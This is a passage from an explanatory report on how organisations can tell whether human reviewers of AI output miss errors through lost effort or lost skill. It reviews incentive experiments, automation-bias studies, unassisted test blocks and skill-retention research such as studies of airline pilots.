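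The bonus has to be a surprise, because someone who hears about it a week early may study for the test, and then the tester can't tell whether effort or knowledge improved. The tester also has to choose at random who gets the offer, because people who volunteer for a paid test are probably keener than their colleagues. Accountability can replace the money. For example, a hospital might tell a doctor, minutes before the session, that a senior colleague will go through every decision with them afterwards.

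### A surprise payment at the start of a test

The cleanest use of this design comes from schools. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues asked whether American pupils score poorly in international comparisons partly because they don't try hard on a test that doesn't count. Earlier researchers had looked for signs of low effort, such as fast guesses, blank answers and pupils' own reports, but these are ambiguous because a pupil who can't do the question also guesses or leaves it blank.

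In the experiment, as described in the working paper by Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), tenth-grade pupils at two American and three Shanghai high schools took a 25-minute test of 25 mathematics questions from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. The pupils knew only that they would take part in a study of decision-making. Just before the test, paid American pupils each received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Paid pupils in Shanghai received 90 yuan on the same terms. The other pupils were not paid.

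The American pupils with envelopes answered about 1.4 to 1.6 more questions correctly than those without, a gain of 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. In Shanghai the gain was about a quarter of a question, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers reran the experiment there in 2018, raising the sample from 280 pupils to 656, and again found no improvement.

The American pupils gained by working harder, not only by guessing. Paid pupils attempted about 10 percentage points more of the questions in the second half of the test, where unpaid pupils had been giving up, and they also got a larger share of their attempts right. The weakest pupils, whose predicted scores were below about 11 out of 25, attempted more questions when paid but scored no higher. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that these pupils may not have understood the material. Reviewers who lack skill should show the same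 pattern, working harder for the reward without doing better.

In the trial registration that Gneezy et al. filed in 2018, unpaid pupils averaged 10.22 correct answers in the United States and 20.50 in Shanghai. The payment therefore closed roughly an eighth of the ten-question gap, which gives a sense of how much of it was due to effort. The figure is crude because the Shanghai average includes the 2018 pupils, the payment effects come from 2016, and the schools were not a representative sample. The working paper estimates that the same gain on the real PISA would have lifted the United States from 36th to 19th in mathematics, so a country can rise far in the rankings while closing only a small part of its gap with the top.

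### The recovery share

The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. The tester needs exposed reviewers, who have worked with the AI, and comparison reviewers, who are similar but have not. Both groups judge the same kind of cases under usual incentives and under high ones. The gap is the comparison reviewers' catch rate minus the exposed reviewers' catch rate, and

recovery share = 1 − (gap under high incentives / gap under usual incentives)

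An invented example:

| | Usual incentives | High incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison reviewers | 80% | 88% |
| Exposed reviewers | 50% | 73% |
| Gap | 30 points | 15 points |

The gap fell from 30 to 15 when everyone had a strong reason to try, so the recovery share is 1 − 15/30, or 50%. At least that half of the gap was probably lost effort.

Both groups need to be offered the bonus, because the comparison reviewers don't do their best without it either. With the bonus they catch 88%, and the exposed reviewers have to be measured against that. A tester who offered it only to the exposed reviewers would see them rise from 50% to 73% and overstate their recovery as 23 of the 30 missing points, or 77%.

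The recovery share also depends on whether the gap between groups is measured in catch rates or in sensitivity (d'). Raising a catch rate from 80% to 88% is harder than raising a lower rate by eight points, because fewer errors are left to catch. Suppose that in each condition both groups wrongly flag the same share of correct items. The gap in d' is then z(80%) − z(50%), about 0.84, under usual incentives, and z(88%) − z(73%), about 0.56, under high ones, so the recovery share becomes 33%. An organisation can use the catch-rate version to estimate how many errors it could get back by motivating people. The d' version is closer to a measure of ability, though it is misleading when reviewers skip items. A tester should choose one as the main measure before seeing the data and publish both.

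The estimate is also noisy because it divides one difference by another. With 400 judgements of planted errors in each of the four cells, the example's 50% has a 95% interval of about 29% to 71%. The true interval is wider, because judgements by the same reviewer tend to be similar. When the usual gap is only a few points, the recovery share means very little, and the tester should report the four catch rates instead.

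#### More looking or more flagging

Catches can rise because reviewers inspect more or because they flag more readily, and the tester can distinguish the two only by the false-alarm rate. Suppose the exposed reviewers in the example wrongly flag 6.25% of correct items under usual incentives. If the bonus makes them inspect more items with the same skill and criterion, both rates rise in proportion, so a catch rate of 73% goes with a false-alarm rate of about 9%. If the bonus only makes them more willing to flag whatever they see, they haven't recovered anything, and a catch rate of 73% goes with a false-alarm rate of about 18%.

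The payment rule strongly affects which of these happens. Paying only for caught errors encourages people to flag everything. Paying a dollar for every correct judgement can reward approving drafts unread when errors are rare. Suppose ten of 100 drafts contain errors. Someone who approves them all unread earns $90. Someone who reads every draft, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct drafts earns $8 plus $81, or $89. If the tester instead pays $9 for each error caught and $1 for each correct draft approved, the careless reviewer still earns $90 but the careful one earns $153. The pupils in the PISA experiment had no such shortcut, because doing nothing lost them all the money in the envelope.

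### Pay and accountability with an automated adviser

Researchers had tested accountability on users of automated aids long before anyone reviewed the output of language models. That work started from a large gap between people with and without an aid, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In the experiment, 80 students did simplified cockpit tasks, half of them with a monitoring aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to prompt them on six occasions when it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, and students without it missed 0.18. The experimenters had assigned the aid and trained everyone the same day, so nobody had lost a skill. The two groups also reported equal effort, which is a reason to distrust people's own accounts of how hard they were looking.

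Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could miss a problem or follow a wrong prompt. Telling some of the pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also tried accountability as a remedy and reported results for people who perceived themselves as accountable. Comparing people by how accountable they feel gives only weak evidence for an incentive effect, because conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation lists a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick among those in which accountability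 raised performance.

A fifty-cent bonus is the same offer to everyone, but telling pilots that somebody will check their work may mean nothing to them if somebody always does. A tester who uses accountability as a manipulation has to ask reviewers afterwards whether they believed the statement.

Experiments that vary pay have given somewhat clearer results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people accept wrong advice when checking takes more effort than it is worth to them. In one of their experiments, 114 people had to say which of four exits led out of a large maze, with suggestions from an AI that was usually right. Each correct maze earned one cent in one half of the test and fifty cents in the other, in random order. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when fifty cents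 was at stake.

Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, so a wrong answer appeared as a line through a wall. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the drawn route reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than twice as much as raising the bonus fiftyfold did (2.47 against 0.93), seemingly because it made checking easier. If a tester raises the bonus and sees only a small recovery, the reviewers may still be able to find the errors but not think it worth the effort.

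Vasconcelos and colleagues report how often people in this experiment accepted wrong suggestions (misses) but not how often they rejected right ones (false alarms), so we can't calculate d' or c to tell whether the bonus raised sensitivity or only shifted the criterion. The design makes a pure criterion shift unlikely, though. Participants earned money for naming the right exit, and the suggestions were usually right, so rejecting one would have cost them money unless they had solved the maze.

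*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) comes closer to measuring recovery, because only some participants could ask an AI for advice. Among those who could, people who stood to earn money for accuracy asked for advice less often and got more answers right. In one of the experiments, money made no difference to correctness when there was no AI. We would expect this pattern if the advice had displaced effort and the money had restored some of it. But the recovery was partial, because even with money at stake, advice lowered the share of correct answers and left people less willing to say they didn't know than people without an AI. People don't lose a skill during an experiment, so the remaining gap must have had another cause, most likely deference. A tester who found the same gap after a year of AI use could easily mistake it for lost skill.

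Higher stakes can make people accept more of an AI's mistakes. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group could earn £1.50 if their accuracy stayed above 75% and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to reach 90%, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The high-stakes group took longer over each decision with the AI but were no more accurate, and they accepted its wrong diagnoses more often. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected its right diagnoses, so the high stakes don't seem to have simply made people agree with the AI more.

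When people first judged a picture correctly and then saw the AI disagree, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group. The difference was just short of significance (p = 0.054), and the sample was small. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgement relied on the AI under pressure. If this happens to working reviewers, a tester who raises the stakes will see them try harder but catch fewer errors, and may conclude that they have lost the skill.

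These experiments give reasonable evidence that money can bring back some of the checking that people skip when they have an AI. None of them reports d' and c for the same reviewers under low and high incentives, so they can't show that sensitivity recovered. The gaps they studied also all arose within the experiment. After months of working with an AI, lost skill may be part of the gap too, and I know of no reason to expect incentives to recover the same share of it.

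### What doctors know and what they do

Health researchers call a similar difference the *know-do gap*. They describe a patient to a doctor on paper, or have someone play the patient, and ask which questions the doctor would ask, which examinations they would do and what they would prescribe. Then they compare the answers with what the same doctor does in the clinic. A doctor who asks about blood in the stool in the test but not in the clinic already knows to ask, so more training on that point would be wasted.

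An organisation can use this design with reviewers by planting an error in ordinary work and later giving those who missed it a similar case as an exam question. If most of the doctors who left the ketoacidosis error in their drafts later recognised the condition in a written case, lost skill would be a poor explanation for the miss.

Besides adding an incentive, however, an exam question tells the doctor that there is something to find and removes the queue of waiting patients. A doctor who does better on paper may have been rushed in the clinic, or may have trusted the draft, without having been lazy. The know-do gap therefore limits how much skill can be missing, but it is weaker evidence of why the skill went unused.

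Watching the doctor at work avoids part of this problem, since the patients, the queue and the time pressure stay the same. An observer acts like a sudden rise in accountability. If a doctor's examinations become more thorough on the day the observer arrives, the doctor already knew how to do them. The tester should give most weight to the first few consultations, because people get used to being watched. As with a bonus, doctors who have never used the AI will also be more careful when observed, so only the difference between the two groups bears on what the AI did.

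### How fast effort and skill come back

The recovery share treats the test as one block, but the order of the cases also helps tell lost effort from lost skill. Effort returns almost at once, though some people persist less for a while after using an AI and may need a few cases to get going. Skill comes back over many cases, and mostly when the reviewer finds out which judgements were wrong.

People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call this *savings*. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured it on himself in the nineteenth century by learning lists of meaningless syllables, waiting until he had forgotten them and measuring how much less time he needed to relearn them. If a rusty reviewer can recover a good part of a skill in an afternoon, a long incentive test gives them time to do so, and the tester will wrongly attribute the improvement to effort.

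Splitting the test into thirds helps. In this invented continuation of the earlier example, comparison reviewers catch 88% throughout, and both groups of exposed reviewers average 73% with the bonus:

| Exposed reviewers | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort came back | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Skill came back during the test | 58% | 74% | 87% |

The recovery share over the whole test is 50% in both rows, but in the first third it is 50% in the top row and zero in the bottom row, where the gap is still 30 points. A tester who wants to measure effort should rely on the early cases, and should shuffle the cases so the early ones aren't easier. Relying on fewer cases makes the estimate less precise, since a third of the test has a third of the errors.

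Withholding feedback during the test slows relearning. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback during training but not during the test, though their aim was to keep people's opinion of the AI steady. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who improved within a session had seen their results partway through. Some improvement may happen even without feedback, because just looking at cases brings things back to mind.

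After the test, practice with feedback can help explain any gap that remains. Suppose the exposed reviewers still trail by 15 points with the bonus in place, and the organisation then has them practise for several sessions with the right answers shown. If they catch up much faster than beginners do, they probably had the skill and lost it. If they improve at a beginner's pace, they may never have learned it, as with people hired after the AI arrived. If they don't improve at all, the tester should suspect that the two groups differed from the start. This comparison requires a group of beginners, and the bonus must stay in place because effort may otherwise fall again while skill recovers.

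### When a bonus doesn't measure effort

The most common failure is a bonus that is too weak. Any effort it fails to restore stays in the gap and looks like lost skill. In the example, a stronger bonus might have raised the exposed reviewers to 80% while the comparison reviewers stayed at 88%, making the recovery share 73% instead of 50%. So the remaining 15-point gap is an upper bound on the skill loss, which could be much smaller.

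An incentive can be weak because of its timing or framing as well as its size. In *Behavioralist Goes to School*, Levitt et al. (2016) found that rewards raised pupils' scores on a low-stakes test when pupils received them immediately, but the effect disappeared when the rewards were delayed. They also found suggestive evidence that people work harder to keep a reward than to gain one, which is why Gneezy and colleagues handed over the cash first. An annual bonus for review quality would be a poor test because reviewers would receive it late and as a gain.

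The same bonus can also be worth less to exposed reviewers than to comparison reviewers. As in the *Queue & AI* model, reviewers expect to gain less from a check when they expect fewer errors, and a year of working with an accurate AI leads people to expect few. Exposed reviewers will therefore respond less to the bonus, even if they are just as skilled and diligent. Telling both groups the true error rate before the test removes most of this problem, provided they believe it.

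Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, had 219 professional and student artists draw two illustrations each, with prizes of up to 10,000 yuan for the best work. Those who had an AI image generator for their second drawing stopped 24 minutes earlier on average, although the prizes were just as large. With the AI, they reached in 15 minutes a quality that otherwise took an hour, and further work added little. Artists tended to stop once the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement, about as strongly with the AI as without it. They seem to have cared as much about quality as before but gained less from each extra minute. Reviewers of an accurate AI are in much the same position, so a bonus has to be large enough to make up for the small return on extra work.

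Testers can check whether a bonus is too weak by trying two sizes. If doubling it brings no more catches, the reviewers are probably catching nearly as many errors as money can get them to catch. A separate measure of effort also helps, like the number of questions the weakest American pupils attempted. If reviewers spend longer and open more files under the bonus but catch no more errors, the bonus was strong enough to change their behaviour, and deference or a lack of skill becomes the more likely explanation.

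The upper bound holds only if the bonus brings the comparison reviewers at least as close to their best as the exposed ones. Suppose the comparison reviewers could catch 95% at full effort but the bonus gets them only to 88%, while the exposed reviewers are already at their limit of 73%. The difference in skill is then 22 points, but the test measures only 15. Exposed reviewers can also make up for lost skill by taking longer. Someone who used to find a fault in four minutes may now need ten, and will take them when a bonus is on offer. Their catch rate then recovers in the test but falls again when they are busy. Keeping the time limits of ordinary work in the test prevents this.

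Payment can also backfire. Many reviewers check things because they think it's their job, and a small cash offer may make the work feel like a poorly paid favour instead, an effect economists call *crowding out*. Working with AI may itself weaken that motivation. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites researchers who found that working with AI often improved people's performance but undermined their intrinsic motivation. It also cites an experiment in which payment plus a prompt to consider other people's answers produced more accurate judgements than payment alone. For doctors and senior engineers, a conversation with a respected colleague may well be a stronger incentive than any sum their employer would realistically offer.

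Crowding out matters most when the same people do both halves of the test, because once an offer of money ends, they see unpaid work differently. The maze experiment has a related problem. One cent for a maze must have felt like very little to people who had just been earning fifty, so some of the difference between the two halves may come from people trying less hard in the one-cent half. The usual-incentives condition should match what reviewers get in their jobs and come before any mention of money.

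Very large rewards carry the opposite danger, *choking*, in which pressure disrupts performance. Johnson's participants may be an example, though his study can't separate pressure from plain difficulty. If the exposed reviewers choke, perhaps because a year of leaning on the AI has left them unsure of themselves, the gap widens and looks like lost skill, whereas choking among the comparison reviewers narrows the gap and looks like recovered effort. A higher catch rate with a moderate bonus than with a large one suggests choking, so a third, intermediate bonus is worth adding if there are enough reviewers.

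If every reviewer works under the usual condition first and with the bonus second, whatever they learn in the first half gets counted as recovery. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowdworkers check the facts in AI-written sentences, and the workers improved so much with practice that evidence gathered by the AI, which had helped them at first, no longer did. A comparison group cancels out this effect only if both groups learn equally fast, and rusty reviewers probably learn faster. Reversing the order for half of the reviewers would fix the practice problem but bring back the crowding-out problem. The safest design is that of the PISA experiment, in which each person takes the test once, with or without the money. It needs about twice as many reviewers, which is a serious obstacle for a hospital department with eleven radiologists.

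## Taking the AI away: unassisted test blocks

A bonus can make reviewers look harder, but some will look harder and still accept the AI's answer. An unassisted block prevents this by switching the AI off. Suppose a radiologist misses tumours that the software failed to mark, but finds tumours of the same kind when she reads scans alone. She still has the skill, so her misses at work must have another cause, such as lost effort or deference.

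A poor result is harder to interpret, because the score depends on both the person's skill and how much effort they make that day. People may still not inspect everything when the AI is switched off. They may even inspect less, because someone used to instant answers can find unaided work tedious and give up sooner. A lower score may therefore reflect low effort carried over from working with the AI rather than lost skill.

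### Building the block

The tester first has to decide what taking the AI away means. A doctor who reads scans marked by an AI can be given the same kind of scan without the marks. But a programmer who reviews an agent's code has nothing to review once the agent is gone. Asking the programmer to write the code would test a different skill, since people can get slower at writing code and stay good at finding faults in it. A test closer to the job would have the programmer review changes written by colleagues, with errors planted in some of them and any AI tool that comments on them turned off. Even this block would miss a weakness in spotting the particular mistakes that AI systems make.

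The cases have to be new to the reviewers, or the block partly measures their memory of them. As with planted errors, the tester also has to account for one set of cases being harder than another.

The tester also needs a comparison group of similar reviewers who have always worked alone, because most people do worse without a good tool than with it, however long they have used it. A gap between the groups when both work alone doesn't prove that anyone got worse. Suppose that exposed reviewers catch 60% of errors without the AI and comparison reviewers catch 75%. If both groups caught 75% a year ago, the exposed reviewers have got worse. If both caught 60%, the comparison reviewers learned something that the exposed reviewers didn't. Telling these cases apart requires a measurement from before the AI arrived.

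A block straight after a session with the AI picks up temporary effects, such as tiredness, annoyance at losing the tool and lingering low effort. A block a week later gives them time to fade. If the gap has gone by then, it probably wasn't lost skill, unless the reviewers spent the week practising without the AI. A gap that is still there may be lost skill or a settled habit of not trying hard.

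Reviewers who know the date of an unassisted block can prepare for it and will try harder, so an announced block comes close to measuring what they can do. An unannounced block comes closer to measuring what they would do if the system failed unexpectedly, but it can be dangerous in live work. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing people who check claims with AI help, Trattner (2026) advises against withholding the tool during real, high-stakes decisions if people would normally be entitled to use it. Simulations and old cases are safer. Some hospitals have nevertheless compared doctors' unassisted detection rates on real patients before and after AI arrived, because their doctors still did some examinations without it.

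### Fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with unassisted blocks on 1,222 people in the United States. The work has since passed peer review, according to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*.

In the first experiment, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen 191 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other 163 worked alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar was then removed, and everyone did the same three final problems without AI. The AI group had been told at the start that the assistant wouldn't be available for some problems, but not when it would be removed. Everyone could skip any problem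 by clicking a button.

On the final three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the controls 73%. The AI group skipped 20% and the controls 11%. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so part of the gap consists of problems that people never tried. Dividing each group's solve rate by the share of problems it attempted gives its accuracy on attempted problems, which is 0.57 / 0.80, or about 71%, for the AI group and 0.73 / 0.89, or about 82%, for the controls. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 11, so skipping explains about a third of it. The same calculation works for the other two experiments:

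| Experiment | Solved (AI group / controls) | Skipped (AI group / controls) | Solved among attempted (AI group / controls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 82% |
| 2, fractions with a pretest | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| 3, reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

Skipping again explains about a third of the gap in the second experiment, and a bit over two fifths in the third. These shares are rough. Other reasonable ways of dividing the first experiment's gap put skipping's share as high as 46%, and all the methods assume that people would have done as well on the problems they skipped as on those they tried. They would probably have done worse, because people tend to skip problems they find hard. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped nine more problems in every hundred than the controls. Skipping therefore accounts for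 between zero and nine points of the 16-point gap, depending on how many of those nine problems they would have solved.

The remaining gap on attempted problems does not have to be a gap in ability either. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so people could enter a hasty guess and move on, and that counts as an attempt. Skipping, in turn, can also reflect a lack of ability, since someone who has no idea how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat skipping as a clear measure of motivation, independent of ability, because there was no penalty for trying.

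The first experiment also has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to ensure that everyone left could do basic fractions. But anyone with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and six of the 191 in the AI group. The remaining controls were therefore more strongly selected for skill, so the 16-point gap is probably too large.

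The second experiment fixed this. All 667 participants first did three easy problems alone. The researchers used only those problems and an attention check to decide whom to exclude, which removed similar shares of both groups. The control group also had a sidebar, showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something from the screen before the final problems. The gap fell to six points (p = 0.020), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Among participants who had solved all three easy problems, the gap was seven points, 78% against 85%.

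Afterwards the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the controls' results. The 12% who said they never used the assistant solved 89%, well above the controls' 77%, although both had done the problems without help. The non-users must have been better at fractions or more conscientious to begin with, even though the easy problems hadn't shown a significant difference between the groups. Those who mainly asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less keen from the start, so their lower scores don't show that copying answers does the damage.

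In the third experiment, 201 people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, in the style of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each person did five questions with either the AI or a sidebar of general tips, then three with neither. The gap between the two groups was 13 points. Answers given in under five seconds also counted as skips, because that is too little time to read the texts. The control group, which had the tips, hardly ever skipped, so the difference in skipping is easier to see here than in the fraction experiments.

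People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so these gaps can't be the loss of an established skill. One explanation is that low effort carried over into the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder than before. Another explanation is practice. The controls had just done a dozen problems by hand and had seen the right solution whenever they got one wrong, while most of the AI group had been reading off answers. In both fraction experiments, the first of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also in the practice set, so the controls may have remembered working it out a few minutes earlier.

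### What a bonus would have added

Participants in the first experiment received $2.60 for about 13 minutes, and those in the other two received $3.40 for 13 to 15 minutes. They were told that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, so someone who skipped all three final problems earned as much as someone who solved them. Flat pay makes the test realistic in one respect, since most reviewers draw a salary whether or not they catch the next error. But it also means the experiments can't distinguish people who couldn't solve a problem from people who didn't want to.

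A high-incentive arm would have helped separate low effort from missing practice. When they removed the AI, the researchers could have offered a random half of each group a dollar per problem solved. Among people with the offer, the gap should mostly close if low effort caused it and mostly remain if missing practice did.

Such an arm would have needed many more people. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of individual scores on the three final problems was about a third of the full scale. With that much variation, it would take around 4,000 participants, about seven times as many as the researchers analysed, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a bonus had closed the six-point gap completely. Detecting that it had closed half the gap would take four times that number. More test problems per person would reduce these numbers, though in a longer test people may start trying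 harder or regain some skill through practice.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and only once, and they say they don't know whether the impairment lasts hours or days. For an organisation with experienced reviewers, the most useful result may be how little exposure it took. If ten minutes with an AI can lower unaided scores by six points or more, a reviewer who goes straight from a morning of AI-assisted work into an unassisted block may score below their ability because of that morning's AI use, even if they have lost no skill over the past year.

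### Trattner's two measures

Trattner separates two questions that are easy to confuse: how much past use of an AI tool affects how well people later judge without it, and how much the tool helps them now. His participants judge whether claims are true, which is close to what reviewers do.

The *epistemic transfer effect* (ETE) answers the question about past use. Let Y be 1 if a person judges a claim correctly and 0 if not, let c be the kind of practice they had, such as practice with an AI that gives its verdict first, and let k be the alternative to which the tester compares it. Then

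ETE(c, k) = average of [Y later, after practice c − Y later, after practice k]

The average is taken over the people and a set of new claims. Everyone takes the later test without the AI, after the same delay (Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days) and with the same other resources, such as ordinary web search. Because nobody can do both kinds of practice and then take the same test, the tester assigns people at random to one kind and compares the group averages.

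The *tool-removal cost* (TRC) answers the question about the present. After practice c, the tester switches the AI on for some new claims and off for others, at random, and calculates

TRC(c) = average of [Y now, AI on − Y now, AI off]

Both values depend on what the tester compares. In Trattner's invented example, people judge 70% of new claims correctly a week after practising with an AI, 70% after practising without one, and 60% after no practice. Accuracy is 20 points higher with the AI on. The ETE is zero against practice alone and +10 against no practice, so people who used the AI learned something, but no more than they would have by practising without it. Trattner calls this combination of a helpful tool and an ETE of zero "verification on loan".

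Neither measure shows why performance differs. An ETE of −10 points means that people who practised with the AI do worse later than people who practised another way. They may have learned less, or they may now try less hard, and the formula can't separate the two because it has no term for effort. Trattner adds that an AI that gives its verdict first differs from one that shows evidence first in several ways at once, including when the verdict appears and how much work the user does. A randomized comparison of the two therefore measures the combined effect of these differences. A negative ETE against practice alone also doesn't show that anyone has got worse since the start.

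Trattner says plainly that tool-removal cost (TRC) doesn't measure skill loss or dependence, though the name suggests a loss. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors alone and 85% with an AI that highlights suspicious passages. The TRC is the difference, 15 points. If the supplier improves the highlighting and the reviewer now catches 95% with it, the TRC rises to 25 points, although the reviewer still catches 70% alone. An organisation that tracks only the TRC could easily mistake an improvement in the tool for a decline in its reviewers' skill, so it should report the unaided score separately.

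Trattner illustrates the difficulty with a study he took part in. The study assigned 552 American adults to practice judging health claims with one of two AI interfaces or with sources alone. Right after practice, people in the two AI groups judged four claims with the AI and then four without it. Their accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% with one interface and from 92.1% to 64.3% with the other. But the unaided claims always came last, when people were more practiced and more tired, so these gaps don't measure the effect of removing the AI alone. To measure that, the study would have had to switch the AI on and off in random order. The comparison of the interfaces about eight days later was inconclusive.

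Liu and colleagues' experiments come close to measuring an ETE against practice alone, since their controls practised without the AI. But the experiments included no delay, and Trattner requires one so that a short-lived state isn't mistaken for a lasting change. Carried-over low effort is most likely to inflate the measured gap when there is no delay.

### Learning a skill and losing one

Most studies that take the AI away test people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes skills people already have from skills they are still forming, a distinction that depends on both the person and the subject. An experienced programmer is still a learner when using an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code).

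Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar library with or without AI, then tested them without it. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the AI group scored 17% lower and saved no significant time, and those who had handed the work over to the AI scored lowest. *Learning Impacts*, a web page that collects such studies, gives the scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the controls, a difference of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the controls' score. It also reports that the gap was largest in debugging, which is a concern for people who will have to check an AI's code. But because the library was new to the developers, the result shows that the AI group learned less about it, not that they lost a skill they already had.

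Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment of this kind in high school mathematics, summarised in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. Pupils with an unrestricted chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice sessions and 17% worse in an exam without it. Pupils with a version built to tutor them did 127% better in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. An exam gives pupils some reason to try, so low effort is a weaker explanation for the unrestricted group's lower scores than it would be in an online study with flat pay. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that this group felt they had learned as much as the others. Reviewers may be equally unaware of what they can't do, which is a good reason to test them and not just ask.

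In a later study of chess training that included a delayed test, players who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the difference persisted weeks after the training ended. Tiredness or irritation is unlikely to last that long, so this is good evidence that the gap was in what the players had learned. But again, they were building a skill rather than maintaining one they already had.

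Less effort during practice doesn't always mean less learning. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, had people practise writing with or without an AI tool. Those with the tool spent less time, typed less and reported less effort, yet they improved more. In a second experiment, tool users did no better than people who had only read an AI-written cover letter, so the learning seems to have come from seeing good examples. Reviewers who read well-made AI drafts all day may learn from them too, although becoming better writers wouldn't necessarily make them better at spotting errors.

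Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, put unassisted blocks before and after the AI and paid a bonus of up to $3.50 for performance. The 132 people they analysed used clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle, some of them could ask an AI for the position of one object or three, depending on their group. Most people got better between the first block and the last. The researchers matched people who had asked for help often with people of similar initial ability who had never asked. In the final block, the frequent users took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 objects correctly, while those who had never asked took 78 seconds and placed 5.0 correctly.

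Being slower and less accurate while a bonus was at stake looks more like having learned less than having stopped trying, since people who had stopped trying would more likely have been quicker. But people chose how often to ask for help, and some may have asked often because they were already struggling. Among the groups the researchers assigned, those who could get three positions did about as well in the final block as those without AI. Those who could get only one did somewhat worse, but the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.08).

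*Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that using an AI harmed people's unassisted performance. In the study, 189 people played a game in which they clicked on the screen to intercept moving objects, and an AI could suggest where to click next. Some players had the AI in both halves of the game, some in one half and some never. Players who had it only in the first eight minutes did worse once it was gone (p = 0.024). But in the second half they scored about the same as players who had never had it, so as far as the experiment could tell, they had lost only the AI's help. Without that comparison group, a tester might well have concluded that the AI had made them dependent.

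The experiment can't rule out a small loss. Each group had fewer than 50 players, and Trattner stresses that a difference that isn't statistically significant is not evidence that two groups are equal. To claim equality, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what difference was too small to matter, then show that the true difference was very likely smaller. The AI in the game also left players more to do than a chatbot that gives finished answers, because they still had to find the suggested spot and click on it in time. Karny and colleagues suggest that a game of quick perceptual decisions gave players less to hand over to the AI. If that is right, reviewers whose AI points to a suspicious area should keep more of their skill than reviewers whose AI gives a verdict. These experiments last minutes and use simple tasks, so they are weak evidence about work that takes years to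 learn.

### Pilots and reactor operators

Airline pilots are a better model of the experienced reviewer because they learned to fly by hand, passed tests on it, and then spent years supervising an autopilot. Casner, Geven and colleagues (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. In the most demanding condition, the pilots flew by hand from the basic instruments. The researchers graded them and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the intended speed, altitude or course.

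The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Lack of effort should have made the pilots fly carelessly as well as navigate badly, but they mostly did badly at one kind of task. Professionals who know that researchers are grading them also have a strong reason to try. So their trouble with navigation was probably a real weakness in skill.

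It is less certain that automation caused the pilots' poor results on the mental tasks. The study had no comparison group of similar pilots who had kept flying by hand. It also had no scores from before its 16 airline pilots moved to automated aircraft, so some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map. Half-hearted effort may also hurt mental tasks more than well-drilled movements. Still, this is some of the best evidence from unassisted blocks on skills that people once had, and it suggests that an organisation should test reviewers on each part of their work separately. A radiologist, for example, may still spot a shadow as quickly as ever but have become worse at deciding what it means.

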